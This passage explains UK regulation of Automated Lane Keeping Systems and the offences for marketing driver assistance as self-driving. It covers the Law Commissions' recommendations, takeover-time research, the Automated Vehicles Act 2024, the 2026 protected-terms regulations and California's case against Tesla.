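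The BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental and leasing, called the plan premature in its *Consultation response on Automated Lane Keeping Systems*. It asked who would be liable if a rented or leased car crashed or was recalled. It also said nobody had settled who should teach drivers what the system could do. This is a particular problem for rental companies because a manufacturer's training may reach a car's first owner but not the person who hires it for a weekend.

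### The Commissions' case study

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission used ALKS as a case study in their third consultation paper, which was open for comment until 18 March 2021. They noted that the ALKS regulation still called the person in the driving seat a "driver", but that it let each country decide what that person could do while the system was on and who was liable for its driving.

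Traffic law was a particular difficulty because an ALKS had to obey the rules of the country where it was operating, and 56 jurisdictions might be involved. The approval form had a yes-or-no answer for each country, but manufacturers did not have to list the relevant laws or explain how the car would comply with them. A single road test in one country could be enough, and the authority granting approval might know nothing about British traffic law.

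The Commissions discussed three examples from the government's call for evidence. In the first, a police officer pulls in behind an ALKS car with a faulty brake light and signals for it to stop, but the regulation did not explicitly require rear-facing sensors. In the second, the car knocks a motorcyclist over at low speed. It must stop after a detectable collision, but no standard specified which collisions it had to detect. In the third, an overhead gantry displays a temporary speed limit, but nothing specifically required the sensors to point upwards.

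Mercedes-Benz said its Drive Pilot system used microphones as well as cameras to detect emergency vehicles and would then ask the person to take over. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) said instead that the person should remain vigilant to "extraordinary external conditions" and would probably notice even a light collision. Yet it also wanted Britain to list every approved ALKS as self-driving, without further checks.

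These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a car needs a vigilant person to notice the police, it relies on that person to respond without an alert, which the Commissions' proposed test ruled out. Drive Pilot's microphones might solve that problem for one model, but that would not mean every system approved under the regulation does.

The chapter ended with three questions that applied well beyond ALKS:

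- How far can the law expect someone who is not monitoring to intervene, whether after a transition demand or in exceptional conditions?
- How safe is safe enough?
- Should individual countries or international bodies decide what counts as self-driving?

The Commissions treated as separate questions whether a vehicle needs monitoring and whether it is safe, since a car could in theory drive itself dangerously. But they said that, in practice, a car that is unsafe without monitoring probably needs it.

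The Law Commissions were concerned by the government's suggestion that the list of self-driving vehicles might simply refer to a UN regulation, so that every Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS) approved under it would qualify automatically. This mattered more because they were also proposing that the person in the driving seat should not be criminally liable for the driving. They wanted a national decision on each vehicle, and accepted that "some ALKS may meet the tests for self-driving while others may not".

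### The government's decision in April 2021

The government received 186 responses to its call for evidence, 104 of them from individuals. According to the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021), 41% of respondents were concerned about treating every approved ALKS vehicle as automated, and 33% were not. When asked about the rules on police and other enforcement vehicles, 44% said ten seconds was not fast enough to comply, and 26% said it was. Some critics thought ten seconds was too short for a distracted person to take over safely, while others thought it was too long when the police might be warning of immediate danger.

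The Department still expected ALKS vehicles to qualify under the 2018 Act, but it dropped the idea of listing them all by default. Each model would first need approval as a whole vehicle, and its ALKS approval would have to include evidence that it could follow British road rules. The Department said that ALKS vehicles were able, and required, to handle all three problem situations. The Secretary of State could also consider any new evidence before listing a model.

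This was partly in line with the Commissions' position, but the burden of proof was different. Officials would list an approved model unless they learned of evidence that cast doubt on its ability to drive itself safely and lawfully. Under the Commissions' scheme, the company would have to make a positive case for its vehicle's safety.

The Department for Transport's *Government paves the way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads*, published on 28 April 2021, said the first self-driving vehicles could be on the roads by the end of that year. The government opened a consultation on changes to the Highway Code the same day. The department's consultation document, *Rules on safe use of automated vehicles on GB roads*, said officials knew of no manufacturer planning to bring Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) to Great Britain before the end of 2021.

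Criminal liability was also unresolved. The Department thought it would seem unfair to prosecute someone because a car they were not controlling had stopped on a motorway without good reason. But under the existing regulations, it could not exempt the driver from the rule against such stops without also exempting the self-driving car. Moving responsibility away from the driver would take an Act of Parliament, and the government was waiting for the Commissions' recommendations.

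### Whether ten seconds is enough

The Department published the TRL review with its response. In it, Kinnear and colleagues examined 40 papers and found no single accepted takeover time. An earlier review of 17 studies concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate. In some experiments, drivers needed an average of two to four seconds to take control, but most of the research used simulators, and the studies did not all measure the same thing.

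Drivers can also take the wheel faster than they can regain full control of the car. In one simulator study, 49 people made a 30-minute commute on each of five days. On the first day, drivers drifted up to two metres from the centre of the lane, and the drift was worst about three seconds after they took over. By the fifth day they stayed within the lane. But as the week went on, more of them continued with what they were doing after the car had told them to prepare to drive. They had 60 seconds' notice, so the results may not apply to a ten-second demand.

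How quickly a person responds also depends on what they were doing beforehand. A meta-analysis of 129 studies found that using a handheld device strongly increased takeover time. In a separate experiment, drivers who had been playing a touchscreen game took about 4.5 seconds longer to notice a cyclist.

Kinnear and colleagues judged that drivers should have enough time to take over in most cases at 60 km/h, if systems worked as specified. They warned that handovers at 70 mph would be riskier, because drivers would have more to take in and mistakes would have worse consequences. The evidence reasonably supports a cautious start in slow traffic. It gives less support to the Department's expectation that people would ignore a transition demand only if they were incapacitated, since none of the studies followed drivers for more than five days.

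Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, developed time limits that adapt to different drivers and situations, as an alternative to a fixed period.

In July 2021, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission summarised the responses to their third paper. They wrote that transition demands raise "significant safety concerns", which regulators should weigh both when approving a vehicle and when deciding whether it can safely drive itself. The warning concerned transition demands in general, and the Commissions said that nothing in the summary represented their decided views.

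In their final report of January 2022, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission were firmer about procedure. They said that approval under Regulation 157 was only the first step and that a system would still need national authorisation.

### ALKS after 2021

Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under Regulation 157 from the German authority in December 2021. The company said cars with the feature would be available in the first half of 2022, for use in congested traffic on suitable stretches of German motorway.

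The UK government confirmed its changes to the Highway Code on 20 April 2022. The Department for Transport's new section defined self-driving vehicles as those the Secretary of State had listed under the 2018 Act, and directed drivers to the list online. Drivers therefore had to check only whether their car was on the list, rather than work out what an ALKS could do. No car then on sale qualified, since the government described the technology on the market as "assistive" and said that drivers had to remain in control.

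CiTTi Magazine's *Highway Code updated to include self-driving vehicles* (2022) reported that people in self-driving vehicles would be allowed to watch built-in screens but not use mobile phones, a distinction that fits the takeover research. Allchorne and McCabe (2022), in *Rules on the safe use of automated vehicles*, reported that their law firm, DAC Beachcroft, had opposed classifying ALKS vehicles as self-driving and had urged the government to define them as incapable of automated driving under the 2018 Act.

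Meanwhile the regulation changed. In June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the UN's vehicle standards forum raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and adopted new provisions on changing lanes, minimal risk manoeuvres and responding to emergency vehicles. The amendments took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157*. On paper, they address two of the main complaints from 2020, that an ALKS could not leave its lane and might not detect a police car. They also allow handovers at the speeds that worried Kinnear and colleagues. At Britain's 70 mph limit, a car covers about 313 metres in ten seconds, nearly twice the distance under the original rules.

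By late 2026 no ALKS had passed the national stage that the Commissions recommended, because the authorisation scheme in the 2024 Act was not yet operating.

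## The offences for marketing driver assistance as self-driving

The Commissions first proposed to ban unauthorised automated driving systems outright, and 65 of the 76 people and organisations who answered that question in the third consultation paper agreed. But by July 2021, when they summarised the responses, the Commissions had found a problem with the definition. An automated driving system has to be capable of the whole driving task, so a system that attempts the task but does it badly may not count as one. A ban could therefore miss the systems that worried the Commissions most, which seem to drive themselves but cannot do so safely.

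The Law Commissions decided to target systems that "purport" to be self-driving, for example through marketing, or that give users the false impression that they need not watch the road. This also made trials simpler, because the original ban would have needed a procedure to exempt them, which several consultees considered unnecessarily bureaucratic.

Under the new approach, a manufacturer could still sell a very capable unauthorised system if the vehicle had technical approval. The law would treat the system as driver assistance, and the manufacturer would have to market it that way.

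### Gaps in the existing law

The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) was concerned about new criminal offences because it thought existing law was adequate. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reviewed that law in an appendix to their final report and found it "cumbersome and uncertain" when applied to self-driving claims.

The main consumer legislation, the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008, prohibited misleading marketing only if it was likely to change an average consumer's "transactional decision", such as whether to buy or keep a product. Someone who borrows a friend's car after reading that it is self-driving makes no such decision, but may still stop watching the road. This gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because an advertisement that misleads a borrower will usually mislead buyers too. It matters more for messages after the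 sale, such as instructions on the car's screen, which are less likely to affect what anyone buys.

The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 made it an offence to supply an unsafe product, punishable by up to 12 months in prison. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the vehicle was unsafe overall, taking account of its warnings and instructions, and the evidence would probably emerge only after an injury. A car with good driver assistance may be safe for someone who uses it correctly, even if its name encourages others to misuse it.

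### Protected words

Recommendation 34 would make it an offence to use certain words to market driving automation for public roads, unless the authorisation authority had specified the feature as self-driving. The Commissions listed "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle". Ministers could add other terms, and the offence would also protect any official symbol for self-driving features.

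The offence would apply to any "commercial practice", a term from consumer law that covers manuals, in-car instructions, press releases and social media posts as well as advertisements. The Commissions extended the offence to commercial vehicles such as vans, but it would not cover academic or policy discussion. They did not protect the word "automated" on its own because the industry uses similar words for gearboxes, windscreen wipers and brakes.

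A disclaimer telling drivers to stay attentive would not excuse an advertisement that called a car self-driving. The Commissions thought the mixed message could itself be dangerous.

The Law Commissions made an exception for technology used only by safety drivers, who test drive the vehicles as part of their job. Safety drivers have specialist training, so the word "self-driving" is unlikely to mislead them. Members of the public who join a trial as passengers are not driving, so the word cannot lead them to neglect that task.

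### Marketing that confuses drivers

Recommendation 35 covers misleading marketing that avoids the protected words. A commercial practice would be an offence if it was likely to confuse licensed drivers about whether an unauthorised technology needs monitoring. A court would consider the whole presentation, including the pictures.

The Commissions took this test from the Scotch Whisky Regulations 2009, which ban the words "Scotch Whisky" on any other drink, as well as any other marketing that creates a "likelihood of confusion on the part of the public". The Commissions' example was a "Tartan" whisky whose label also says it was not made in Scotland. A careful shopper might notice the disclaimer, but many others would not.

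Consumer law often judges marketing by its effect on a reasonably careful person. The Commissions rejected that standard because a careful driver would read the manual and never look away from the road, whatever an advertisement suggested. Drivers who skip the manual are the most likely to hurt someone, and pedestrians need protection from them.

The SMMT worried that dropping the reference to a prudent person might legitimise irresponsible behaviour, such as leaving the driving seat while an assistance feature was on. The Commissions replied that drivers would remain fully liable for their own offences, whether or not a court convicted the manufacturer. This answers the legal point, but it is less clear how a court would decide whether drivers were likely to be confused, since survey results vary with the wording of the question.

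### Foreign marketing and civil enforcement

Marketing made for one country is often visible in another. Recommendation 36 would give a business a defence if it engaged in the practice from outside Great Britain and took all reasonable precautions to avoid misleading drivers there. The business might restrict access to the material, or make very clear which countries it applied to.

The Commissions also thought that civil action could be more effective than prosecution. Under Recommendation 37, an enforcement agency could accept a voluntary undertaking from a business or ask a court to order the business to stop. Existing consumer legislation offered similar powers, but only against conduct that harmed consumers collectively, and a confused driver might be an employee in a company van rather than a consumer. For the same reason, Recommendation 38 would have the Transport Secretary nominate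 an agency, probably an existing one such as the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, instead of leaving enforcement to consumer bodies.

### What Parliament enacted

Part 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains both offences, in sections 78 and 79, but differs from the recommendations in several ways:

| Element | The Commissions' recommendations | 2024 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected words | Five terms, with a power to add more | Ministers choose all the terms by regulation |
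| What must have authorisation | The particular feature | The vehicle |
| Confusion | Whether the technology needs monitoring | Whether the vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally" |
| Safety drivers | An exception to the first offence | Outside the definition of "end-user" |
| Defence of taking all reasonable precautions | Both offences, for marketing from outside Great Britain | Protected words: only for marketing aimed solely abroad. Confusion: any business |
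| Publishers and other third parties | No specific defence | A defence if they had no reason to suspect an offence |
| Maximum penalty | None specified | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
| Civil enforcement | An agency that the Secretary of State nominates | The Secretary of State |

The change from features to vehicles seems to leave a gap. Suppose a car is authorised because it can drive itself on motorways, but its feature for towns is only driver assistance. Recommendation 34 would make it an offence to call the town feature "self-driving", but both offences in the Act concern unauthorised vehicles. Ministers can limit a protected term to particular descriptions of authorised vehicle, but that would not easily separate two features of the same car. Consumer law might still cover the claim. The gap will matter more once authorised cars are on sale, because their drivers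 will have to know which feature is on.

The Act also gives businesses a wider defence to the confusion offence. A manufacturer can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, even if its advertisement confused people, and wherever it made the advertisement. Some protection for careful businesses is reasonable because the offence can carry a prison sentence, but this defence moves the offence away from the Commissions' focus on the effect on drivers.

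In other respects the Act is tougher. Courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot travel autonomously, safely and legally, so a company cannot defend its advertisement by arguing that the car drives itself. Directors and managers can be personally guilty if they consented to an offence or their neglect led to it. A business can commit either offence from anywhere in the world.

### Choosing the words

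The government consulted on the list of terms from 10 June to 1 September 2025. Its paper, *Automated vehicles: protecting marketing terms* (2025), proposed eight:

- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving.

Grammatical variations such as "self-drive" and "drives itself" also count. The government left out "travel autonomously", the phrase in the Act's own test, because it thought the wording too legalistic to appeal to drivers. It protected only English terms and relied on the confusion offence to cover misleading marketing in Welsh and other languages.

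The draft regulations protected the words "automated" and "autonomous" only when they described the whole vehicle, because carmakers already sell features such as autonomous emergency braking. The technology trade body techUK agreed, saying that companies had to be able to describe automated features without suggesting that the whole vehicle was self-driving. It also wanted a tighter definition of the confusion offence. ITS UK (2025), which represents the transport technology industry, supported protected terms but warned that they could create further confusion as vehicles with different abilities arrived in stages.

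The government reported strong support in its summary of the outcome. According to Simmons & Simmons, it confirmed that the restriction on "automated" and "autonomous" also covers descriptions of a vehicle's overall driving capability. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the restriction by using either word to describe how the car drives instead of the car itself. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of the minister's letter to the Transport Committee, adds that the government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to be dealt with under the confusion offence and was considering further guidance.

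The minister signed the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 1 July 2026 and laid them before Parliament six days later. They take effect on 7 January 2027. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), the confusion offence starts on the same day, so neither offence is in force in late 2026. Until authorisation begins, businesses may use the protected terms only for vehicles listed under the 2018 Act.

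General consumer law already prohibits giving consumers false or misleading information, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Morgan Lewis notes that the Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the Act without going to court first, and it can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater. Such a fine may threaten a large carmaker more than the new offences do, although the authority can impose it without the specialist knowledge of driving that the Commissions wanted an enforcer to have.

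### Five cases

Marketing adaptive cruise control as "self-driving" is an offence under both the Commissions' scheme and the Act, even with a warning to stay alert. The government's consultation paper gives the example of a "self-driving" car that operates "under human supervision". Accurate statements can also break the rule. A television advertisement for a car on sale may not say that the company has applied for authorisation to let it drive itself, because viewers may remember the link to self-driving and miss the qualification. The same statement is legal in a press release about a car that is not yet on the market. Punishing a true statement is severe, but a rule that depended on how well each company worded its caveats would be much harder to enforce.

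"Autopilot" is not a protected term, so whether a driver assistance system can be sold under that name depends on whether the marketing as a whole is likely to confuse drivers. The Commissions thought "autopilot" might meet that test. In 2020 Euro NCAP called the name "inappropriate as it suggests full automation", and criticised promotional material that did not match the handbook. The government accepted that a company might be able to use the name without misleading anyone. The American survey of people who use these systems gives some support for looking beyond names, since more users of Super Cruise than of Autopilot were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. The disadvantage of judging the marketing as a whole is that a manufacturer may not know whether its marketing is legal until a court decides.

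In "self-drive" van hire, the customer does the driving. Under Recommendation 34, the rental company would commit no offence, because it is not describing driving automation. Under the Act, "self-drive" is a variation of a protected term, so the company may have to rely on a defence. It would need to prove that it did not mean anything to do with automation and that nobody could reasonably have understood it that way. An ordinary van rental company should manage this easily, but the Commissions' version was simpler because it required no such proof.

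An insurance advertisement that shows a driver not watching the road could be an offence if the car is a recognisable model that is not authorised as self-driving, because the confusion offence covers the promotion of any product or service. A newspaper that prints the advertisement has a defence if it had no reason to suspect a problem, but loses it if it keeps printing the advertisement after a warning from the regulator. The insurer cannot use that defence because it supplies the advertised service. It would have to show that it had taken all reasonable precautions.

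A manufacturer might publish a video truthfully telling Californians that its car has permission to drive itself there. If British drivers are also likely to see the video, the manufacturer has to take all reasonable precautions to keep it from them or to make clear that it isn't for them. The Commissions' proposed defence depended on the business acting from outside Great Britain. For protected words, the Act's defence depends on the intended audience. This makes more sense for online video, because a British marketing team may produce material for customers anywhere.

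### California and Tesla

The Commissions cited California's existing rule, which prohibits manufacturers and their agents from advertising a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the state's requirements. The rule also covers terms that would probably lead a "reasonably prudent person" to believe a vehicle is autonomous, a test the Commissions rejected. Unlike California's rule, the British confusion offence can also apply to insurers.

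California's Department of Motor Vehicles began a case against Tesla in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted an administrative law judge's decision that Tesla's marketing had been misleading. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and said it would not suspend the company's sales licence.

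The prudent person test did not prevent a finding against Tesla, so the Commissions' stricter standard may matter less for prominent brand names than for advertisements with careful disclaimers. The case also took more than three years. A British regulator could ask a court for an injunction without waiting for a criminal trial, but it would still have to argue, as in the Tesla case, about what drivers understood, unless the marketing used a word on the protected list.

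This directly affects Tesla, which has sold its more advanced system in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". From 7 January 2027, using that name to sell the system to British drivers would be an offence unless the car had authorisation or a listing, because the name contains a protected term. Including the word "supervised" would not change this. Tesla could avoid that offence by choosing a name with none of the eight protected terms, but the rest of its marketing would still have to avoid confusing drivers. Britain has not authorised any Tesla as self-driving, so in law the supervised system can only be driver assistance.
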